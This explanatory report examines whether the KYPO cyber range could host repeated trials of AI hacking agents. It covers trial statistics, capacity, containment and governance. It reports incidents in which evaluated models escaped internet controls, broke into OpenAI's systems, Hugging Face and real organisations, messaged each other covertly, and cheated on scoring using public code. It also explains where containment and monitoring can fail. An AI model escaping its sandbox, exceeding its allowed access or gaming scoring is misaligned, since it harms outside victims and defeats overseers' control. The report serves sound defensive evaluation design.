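| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The Last Ones is the 32-step attack on an imitation company network. It and Cooling Tower both use small networks without active defences, and the attacker starts with access to them. The Mythos Preview results in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* come from a newer version of the model than the one AISI first tested. The newer version was the first to complete Cooling Tower. Each run could use up to 100 million tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and AISI found that a larger budget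 would probably have raised the scores.

The average number of steps reached can show differences between models that the number of completed runs does not. NIST, the American standards agency, reported that Kimi K3, a Chinese model with public weights, reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average. An older open model, GLM-5.2, averaged 11 steps, and the strongest American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 completed one run in ten. A shorter series could easily have included no completed run, but the average progress would have been much the same.

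AISI intended Zero Energy to be much harder. It spent five months designing, building and securing the range with SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The network imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI did not deliberately leave a way in and expected the range to remain unsolved for some time, but two models solved it the first time AISI used it.

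Constantin reported that GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per solution, and GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and $429. AISI did not count a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra, which ended early because of an infrastructure fault. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026. Twelve consecutive runs of that length would take more than four days, so AISI must have had several copies of the range running at once. At the median price, twelve runs cost about $2,000 in model use, which is little compared with the cost of building the range.

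The two Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its ranges before. It is the best argument for emulation in any of these studies, because neither a simulator with a fixed list of actions nor Incalmo's five general tasks could have shown it.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports limits of the result that AISI itself described. The range had automatic security controls but no security team watching and responding. It was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users. A configuration error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. The models had no passwords, but they started roughly where an intruder would be after getting a first foothold.

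Repeating the trials doesn't reveal this kind of error. If all the copies have the same mistake, the results are consistent across trials and the comparison between models stays fair, but the task is easier than described. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version, one outside the network and one with a foothold inside.

The models had no internet access on Zero Energy. In August 2026, AISI reported that agents in another cyber evaluation had used their internet access to act against real people, which their task did not call for. It paused its riskiest cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, describes tighter controls on internet access, monitoring of evaluations while they run, and a review of how the institute designs them. Most testing could then resume.

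### No known trial on KYPO or CyberRangeCZ

No trial of an AI intrusion agent on any generation of KYPO or on the CyberRangeCZ Platform appears to have been published. None of the range studies above used either platform. In March 2026, Jimeno Miguel and Izal Azcárate wrote that KYPO CRP had hosted exercises with hundreds of participants and supported research as well as teaching, but they did not mention AI attackers. A student thesis or an internal project report could easily escape notice, and somebody may have connected an agent to a sandbox without writing about it.

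The absence is a little surprising, because Masaryk University had both a range and a project on AI attackers for more than three years. Timing probably explains part of it. When AI-Dojo began in 2022, its agents needed a fast simulator much more than a range that takes minutes to build each network. By the time language models could make good use of such a range, the project was nearly over and a successor was replacing KYPO CRP. The university's newer AI projects, CITADEL Range and CYBER-EDU, may still fill the gap.

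MHBench is the closest thing to a trial on KYPO. It shows that AI attackers can work through networks configured with Ansible on an OpenStack cloud, and that researchers can run hundreds of trials on those networks. It doesn't test KYPO's sandbox service, management network or logs, which are the parts an evaluator would adopt.

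## Could KYPO serve as shared infrastructure for repeated AI trials?

KYPO CRP already does much of the routine work that repeated trials require. It builds many copies of a network from the same files, and a script can create and delete the copies. A university could use it now to compare weaker agents on small networks, if someone wrote the code to start and score the agents. It isn't ready for the strongest agents of 2026, because its developers designed the isolation for students.

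The table rates KYPO CRP as it comes, before an operator adds anything.

| Requirement | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Identical fresh starts | Partly met | A pool uses one commit, but packages and disk images can change over time |
| Control by program | Met | Scripts can build and delete sandboxes and collect the records |
| Scoring of partial progress | Partly met | The platform scores submitted answers, not control of machines |
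| Active defenders | Unmet | Authors have to supply their own |
| Ordinary user traffic | Unmet | Authors have to supply their own |
| Realistic size | Unknown | No published test of a large sandbox on KYPO CRP |
| Isolation | Partly met | Adequate for supervised students, too weak for capable agents |
| Upkeep | Unmet | Active development has ended, and the successor's future is unknown |

### The requirements in detail

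Fresh starts are enough for trials in the same week, when packages and disk images have little time to change. Comparing results with those of a model released a year later is harder. An evaluator could save the disk images and also rerun the same reference agent each time. If the agent's success rate changes by more than chance would explain, the range has probably changed. The reference agent should use a model with public weights, because a company can alter or withdraw a model it offers only through its own service.

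A script can manage KYPO's sandboxes, but KYPO has no tools for managing agents. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes software that manages agents for an open benchmark with eight company-like networks. The software starts each agent in its own container, waits for the target machines to be ready and cleans up after the run. It also records why a run ended, such as the agent finishing, running out of steps or failing to log in to its model. In August 2025, AISI published the Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit, a set of tools for evaluating agents safely, but nobody appears to have connected it to KYPO.

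Partial progress matters because agents often stop halfway. In the trials *RangeFactory* describes, between 24.5% and 47.0% of the runs that broke into the first machine failed to complete the attack. A plain success rate would not distinguish these runs from ones that never got in. RangeFactory therefore puts a secret objective on every vulnerable machine. Liu and colleagues check each machine for a marker file, and a marker in the administrator's folder shows that the agent gained full control.

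KYPO's training tasks can score individual steps, but only in a fixed order and only from the answers an agent submits. An evaluator could use `variables.yml` to put a different secret on each machine in every sandbox, and write a small scoring program that accepts the secrets in any order. KYPO's topology format lets an author list network ports to monitor. Monitoring those ports could show whether an AI defender kept the services running or stopped the attack by blocking everyone's access.

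Defenders and ordinary users take more work, since a KYPO author has to find or write the software for them before Ansible can install it. In some of Liu and colleagues' networks, an AI defender reacts to repeated failed logins and noisy scans. Some machines also restart from time to time, a simpler addition that removes an attacker who hasn't prepared a way back in. Of the benchmark's 156 internal hosts, 113 are decoys that play no part in the intended attack, and agents wasted many steps on hosts without a useful weakness. An author can add a decoy to KYPO with a few lines in the topology definition, although each one uses memory and disk space.

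Liu and colleagues' networks have 15 to 23 hosts each. KYPO's format allows networks of that size, but Cylab's capacity test used sandboxes of only four machines. KYPO's documentation also advises against connecting a host to more than one network, which scenario designers often do to make an attacker take over one machine before reaching the next. On KYPO, they would need firewall rules to get the same effect.

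Upkeep affects security as well as convenience, because an agent that can exploit known flaws in old software may also be able to exploit them in an old platform. A new project should therefore start with the CyberRangeCZ Platform, after checking that its maintainers fix security flaws promptly.

### How many trials a comparison needs

A single attempt can give a misleading ranking. On their first attempts at Liu and colleagues' internal networks, Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi 2.6 each completed 12.2% of the tasks. Over three attempts, Opus averaged 15.0% and Kimi 5.7%. The gap might shrink or grow with more attempts, and the Opus figures exclude runs the model refused for safety reasons.

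An agent's results vary between runs because it makes different choices each time. In one run, GPT-5.5 tried a ready-made attack on a vulnerable service and failed. In another, it wrote its own attack and took over the machine.

An evaluator can express the remaining uncertainty with a Wilson interval, a range of plausible values for the true success rate. For a measured rate *p* in *n* trials, its ends are:

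(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *z* = 1.96, intervals calculated this way contain the true rate about 95% of the time.

| Successes | Measured rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 30% | 11% to 60% |
| 5 of 10 | 50% | 24% to 76% |
| 6 of 10 | 60% | 31% to 83% |
| 50 of 100 | 50% | 40% to 60% |

Five successes in ten trials could come from an agent that usually fails or one that usually succeeds. In AISI's ten trials of each model on The Last Ones, Mythos Preview succeeded six times and GPT-5.5 three times. The uncertainty intervals for these results overlap widely, so the trials don't show whether Mythos Preview is better.

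If two models had true success rates of 60% and 30%, an evaluator would need about 42 trials of each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the rates were 60% and 50%, the evaluator would need about 390 trials of each. A hundred trials can therefore reveal large differences between models but will often miss small ones.

Running more trials on one network improves only the estimate of an agent's performance on that network. If an evaluator can run 100 trials and wants to know how well the agent performs in general, ten trials on each of ten networks will usually be more informative than 100 on one.

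### How long 100 trials would take

The time depends mainly on the size of the network and the length of a trial. The basic estimate below uses these assumptions:

- One server like Cylab's holds 30 sandboxes of four small machines.
- Building a batch of 30 takes 30 minutes. Bokri gave no build times, so this is a guess based on the ten minutes Fišarová's single sandbox took.
- Each trial lasts two hours, the limit that Liu and colleagues set. Their agents took 81 to 111 minutes on average.
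- Saving the records and deleting the sandboxes takes ten minutes.

Three batches of 30 and one of 10 would then take 4 × 160 = 640 minutes, or 10 hours and 40 minutes. An evaluator could start the series in the evening and have the results the next morning.

The total time depends heavily on the guessed build time. If the server built the sandboxes one at a time, at ten minutes each, the builds alone would take nearly 17 hours, and the series would finish after about 19, even if each agent started as soon as its sandbox was ready. Only about 13 sandboxes would be running at once, so room for 30 would not help.

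Larger networks reduce the number of sandboxes that fit. The table keeps the 30 minutes for building and ten for cleaning up.

| Network and trial length | Sandboxes at once | Time for 100 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Four small machines, 2 hours | 30 | 10 hours 40 minutes |
| 22 small Linux hosts, 2 hours | 5 | 53 hours |
| 22 hosts with 8 GB of memory and 40 GB of disk, 2 hours | 1 | 11 days |
| The same 22 larger hosts, 15.4 hours | 1 | 67 days |

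The larger hosts match one of KYPO's standard machine sizes and would suit a company's Windows network. GPT-6.2 Astra's median time on Zero Energy is 15.4 hours. One server is plenty for short trials on small networks, but an institution running trials of that length on realistic networks would need several.

### How a shared server could distort the results

Cylab's server had fewer than half as many logical processors as virtual ones. If every virtual machine were fully busy, a password search that normally takes an hour would take more than two, and the agent would run out of time. The usual slowdown would probably be smaller, because agents spend much of a trial waiting for their models to respond. But if 30 agents started with the same heavy scan, they would all slow down.

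This also makes the trials less independent. If a busy disk causes a service to fail in one sandbox, the service is more likely to fail in the others too. To account for this, statisticians divide the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the batch size and *ρ* the correlation between results in the same batch. No one has measured this correlation on KYPO, but with four batches of 25 and an illustrative value of just 0.05, the divisor is 2.2. The 100 trials then give about as much information as 45 independent ones, and the interval for a 50% success rate widens from 40–60% to 36–64%.

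Mixing the models within every batch would prevent one model from being the only one tested when the server is slow. An evaluator could also limit agents by both steps and time, and run a fixed, scripted attack in one sandbox of each batch. If the script took longer than usual, the server was probably overloaded. A more direct test would compare how the same agent performs alone and beside 29 others.

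The connection to the model can also cause problems. Thirty agents may exceed the model provider's request limit, or all stop when its service fails. Liu and colleagues calculated success rates only from completed runs, leaving out those stopped by such faults or by refusals. This is reasonable for technical faults, but refusals need to be counted separately, because a model that refuses half the time is less dangerous in ordinary use than its success rate in the other half suggests.

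### Keeping an agent inside the range

An agent has to reach its language model, which usually runs in a company's data centre, while the range stays closed. The safest arrangement is to keep the agent's control program outside the sandbox. The program sends each command to an attack machine over SSH, reads the output and passes it to the model, so the attack machine needs no internet connection. A trainee's SSH key on KYPO already gives this kind of access.

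Many ready-made agents instead run on the attack machine and contact the model from there. An operator can place a filter between the machine and the model that accepts only requests to that model, but the agent can then attack the filter.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) shows how serious a failure at such a point can be. In July 2026, models in the company's internal cybersecurity evaluations got around the controls that kept them off the internet. They exploited previously unknown flaws in a shared software installation service that had limited internet access. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets.

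The agents also used the shared service to exchange messages, although they were supposed to work separately. Besides being a security problem, this would make the results of repeated trials misleading. If one agent finds a way in and tells 29 others, the evaluator counts 30 successes from a single discovery.

The failures in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) were simpler. The company reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which models had broken into real systems belonging to three organisations. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside evaluation partner had left a connection open. The models mostly assumed that what they found was part of the exercise. In one scenario, the invented target company had the same name as a real website.

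KYPO CRP has weaknesses of both kinds. Its sandboxes can reach the internet by default, as Anthropic's test machines could. The sandboxes' management nodes also share a network with the platform's server, which an agent could attack as OpenAI's agents attacked the shared service. These weaknesses may be acceptable for students, who usually work for a few hours under supervision and could face discipline for attacking the platform. But an AI agent may keep trying for days, and many copies may try at once. Evaluators also often switch off the safeguards that a public model has, so they depend more on the range to contain the model.

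It helps that each sandbox has only one link to the network outside, its management access node (MAN), so an operator knows where to put the controls. For capable agents, the operator would need at least these additions:

- dedicated servers with no connection to the university's ordinary network
- a firewall outside OpenStack that blocks everything except the control program's connections, with a test of every path from inside before each series
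- rules that stop the MANs from contacting one another and limit their access to the platform's server
- software packages on a server that has no internet access and that agents can't write to
- live monitoring by someone with the power to stop a trial
- invented company names under `.test`, an internet ending that nobody can register

KYPO's installation instructions require two public addresses without firewall restrictions, but an AI range needs restricted network access. Cylab put its portal behind a VPN for outside partners, and an evaluator could do the same.

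KYPO's own command log has too many gaps for live monitoring. The control program outside the sandbox has access to every command and reply, and an agent inside can't switch it off. OpenAI calculated that its monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, if it had been running on these evaluations.

The choice of tasks affects containment too. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages came from this group. Stuck agents kept looking for other ways to get the answer. An evaluator can reduce this by using only tasks with a known solution and by letting agents report that they are stuck. But a range such as Zero Energy, which has no planned way in, is useful because nobody knows whether an agent can solve it, and such tasks need the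 strictest isolation.

A KYPO installation with these additions could be suitable for trials of agents that rely on known attacks. Before it is used with the strongest models, an outside security team should try to break out of it, although a failed attempt wouldn't prove that an AI agent would fail too.

### Open and closed scenarios

Publishing scenarios lets anyone rebuild the network, look for mistakes and repeat the trials. Researchers can also compare a new agent with earlier ones on the same machines. Singer and colleagues released their networks and attack system for these reasons. They also argued that tools useful to both attackers and defenders have historically helped defenders more, and that real attackers already use language models. The historical argument is reasonable but may not hold for an agent that needs much less skill from its user than older tools did.

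Poorer institutions would gain the most from open scenarios, as CONCORDIA hoped they would from the free platform. Liu and colleagues also argue that a lack of open ranges makes it harder to notice new AI risks early. But an open range doesn't cover the cost of model use or give a university access to models without safeguards.

The main argument against publication is that solutions can enter the training data of later models. An agent with internet access can also look them up, as one did in Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues' study. In the OpenAI incident, agents read the public paper and code for their evaluation to learn how the scoring worked. Most of them had cheated to get the correct answer, which they could work out from the public code. Random answers for each sandbox would prevent agents from doing this, but an agent could still remember the route through the network.

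Liu and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how much such knowledge helps. GPT-5.5 completed 31.7% of the internal-network tasks when given only the entry point's address, and 46.3% when given more concrete hints about the network and its weaknesses. A full published solution could help even more.

Attackers can also practise on open ranges, but they already have many places to do so, and another empty network probably gives them little. Records of successful attacks are more useful for training an attacking model. RangeFactory reports collecting 5,541 labelled attack records and suggests that they may help train future agents. The operators of a shared range could publish its software and success rates while keeping such records private.

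### An open platform with private scenarios

KYPO's software and scenarios are separate, so the platform, the file format and some practice scenarios can be public while the test scenarios stay in a private Git repository. Before testing, the organisation in charge could publish the commit identifier of each private scenario. When it later released the files, anyone could use the identifiers to check that nobody had changed them after seeing the results.

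This wouldn't keep a scenario secret from the company whose model is being tested. If the model runs on the company's servers, every command and its output passes through them, and after a few trials the company could reconstruct much of the network. A contract can forbid the company to keep this data or train on it, but the evaluator can't easily verify compliance. The evaluator can avoid the problem only by running the model on its own hardware.

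Private scenarios also go out of date, and replacing them by hand is slow. AISI spent five months on Zero Energy. RangeFactory shows how software could speed this up. It filtered 23,789 combinations of known vulnerabilities down to 1,840 that looked workable, then accepted the 1,148 on which a complete attack succeeded. Building a candidate and making a first attempt at the full attack took 16.2 minutes on average. In a check of 150 accepted ranges, 97.3% preserved the original vulnerability's behaviour.

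These ranges are only partly new to an agent, because the individual vulnerabilities are public. They test whether it can combine known attacks in an unfamiliar network, not whether it can find new flaws. Every range also has three layers with one vulnerable machine in each, a pattern an agent could learn. A shared range would still need some scenarios from human experts.

Evaluators could test whether keeping scenarios private changes the results. Suppose an agent succeeds in 70 of 100 trials on public scenarios and 50 of 100 on private ones. The gap is 20 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 7 to 33. The private scenarios might be harder, so evaluators should also run an older model that finished training before the public ones appeared. If the older model does equally well on both, memorisation is a likely explanation for the newer model's gap.

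The compromise is better than publishing everything or nothing, but outsiders have to trust the organisation that keeps the scenarios until their release. A few independent auditors could inspect them earlier under a confidentiality agreement and might catch mistakes like the configuration error in Zero Energy.

### Who would pay for, host and govern it

Model use would be a modest part of the budget at first. A hundred trials would cost $1,500 at the highest price in Singer and colleagues' study, and about $16,800 at GPT-6.2 Astra's median price per solution on Zero Energy. Staff would probably cost more, since the range needs OpenStack administrators, scenario authors and people on call whenever agents are running.

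Public AI safety institutes are now more likely funders than the foundation that Masaryk University once planned, because they need the results and could share the cost of scenarios. AI companies could pay for trials of their own models, as long as they had no say in choosing the scenarios or publishing the results.

The main alternative to KYPO is a commercial range. Besides hosting ranges, SpecterOps advertises dozens of ready-made scenarios and develops custom ones. An institute in a hurry may reasonably prefer a hosted range to running OpenStack itself. But the institute would then depend on one supplier, and other researchers couldn't inspect or rebuild the range unless the supplier agreed.

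Masaryk University has the most experience with KYPO and would be a natural host. e-INFRA CZ calls the Czech research cloud MetaCentrum the "optimal choice" for such a platform, which may be true for teaching. But capable AI agents shouldn't share a cloud with other researchers' work, so the host would need separate hardware.

The range would also need rules about who may bring an agent, who sees the private scenarios and who can stop a trial. OpenAI's experience shows why the authority to stop a trial has to be clear. An internal team noticed some of the agents' messages and unauthorised internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in July didn't know how significant this activity was. The company now expects staff to pause the relevant activity after a severe alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

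A shared range involves at least two organisations, so it could easily repeat the misunderstanding that Anthropic described. The agreement between host and evaluator should specify who cuts off internet access, and both should test that it is off. The agreement should also specify who warns outsiders if an agent escapes, because the two affected organisations Anthropic was able to reach hadn't noticed the break-ins themselves.

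Linking several sites would be useful mainly for checking results. If four universities each ran 25 trials from the same files and disk images, large differences between their results would point to a fault in one installation or an overloaded server. The sites wouldn't need a live connection for this. The tunnels that Snellings automated would make sense for special equipment that can't be moved, but each tunnel gives an agent another possible way out, and the site at the other end may have weaker security.

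Institutions without a cloud could take part by writing scenarios. Cyber Sandbox Creator uses the same files as KYPO CRP and, according to Vykopal and colleagues, the same format for recorded events. An author could build a small scenario on a laptop, test the scoring there and send the files to the shared range. The author would need to keep those files private until the trials ended.
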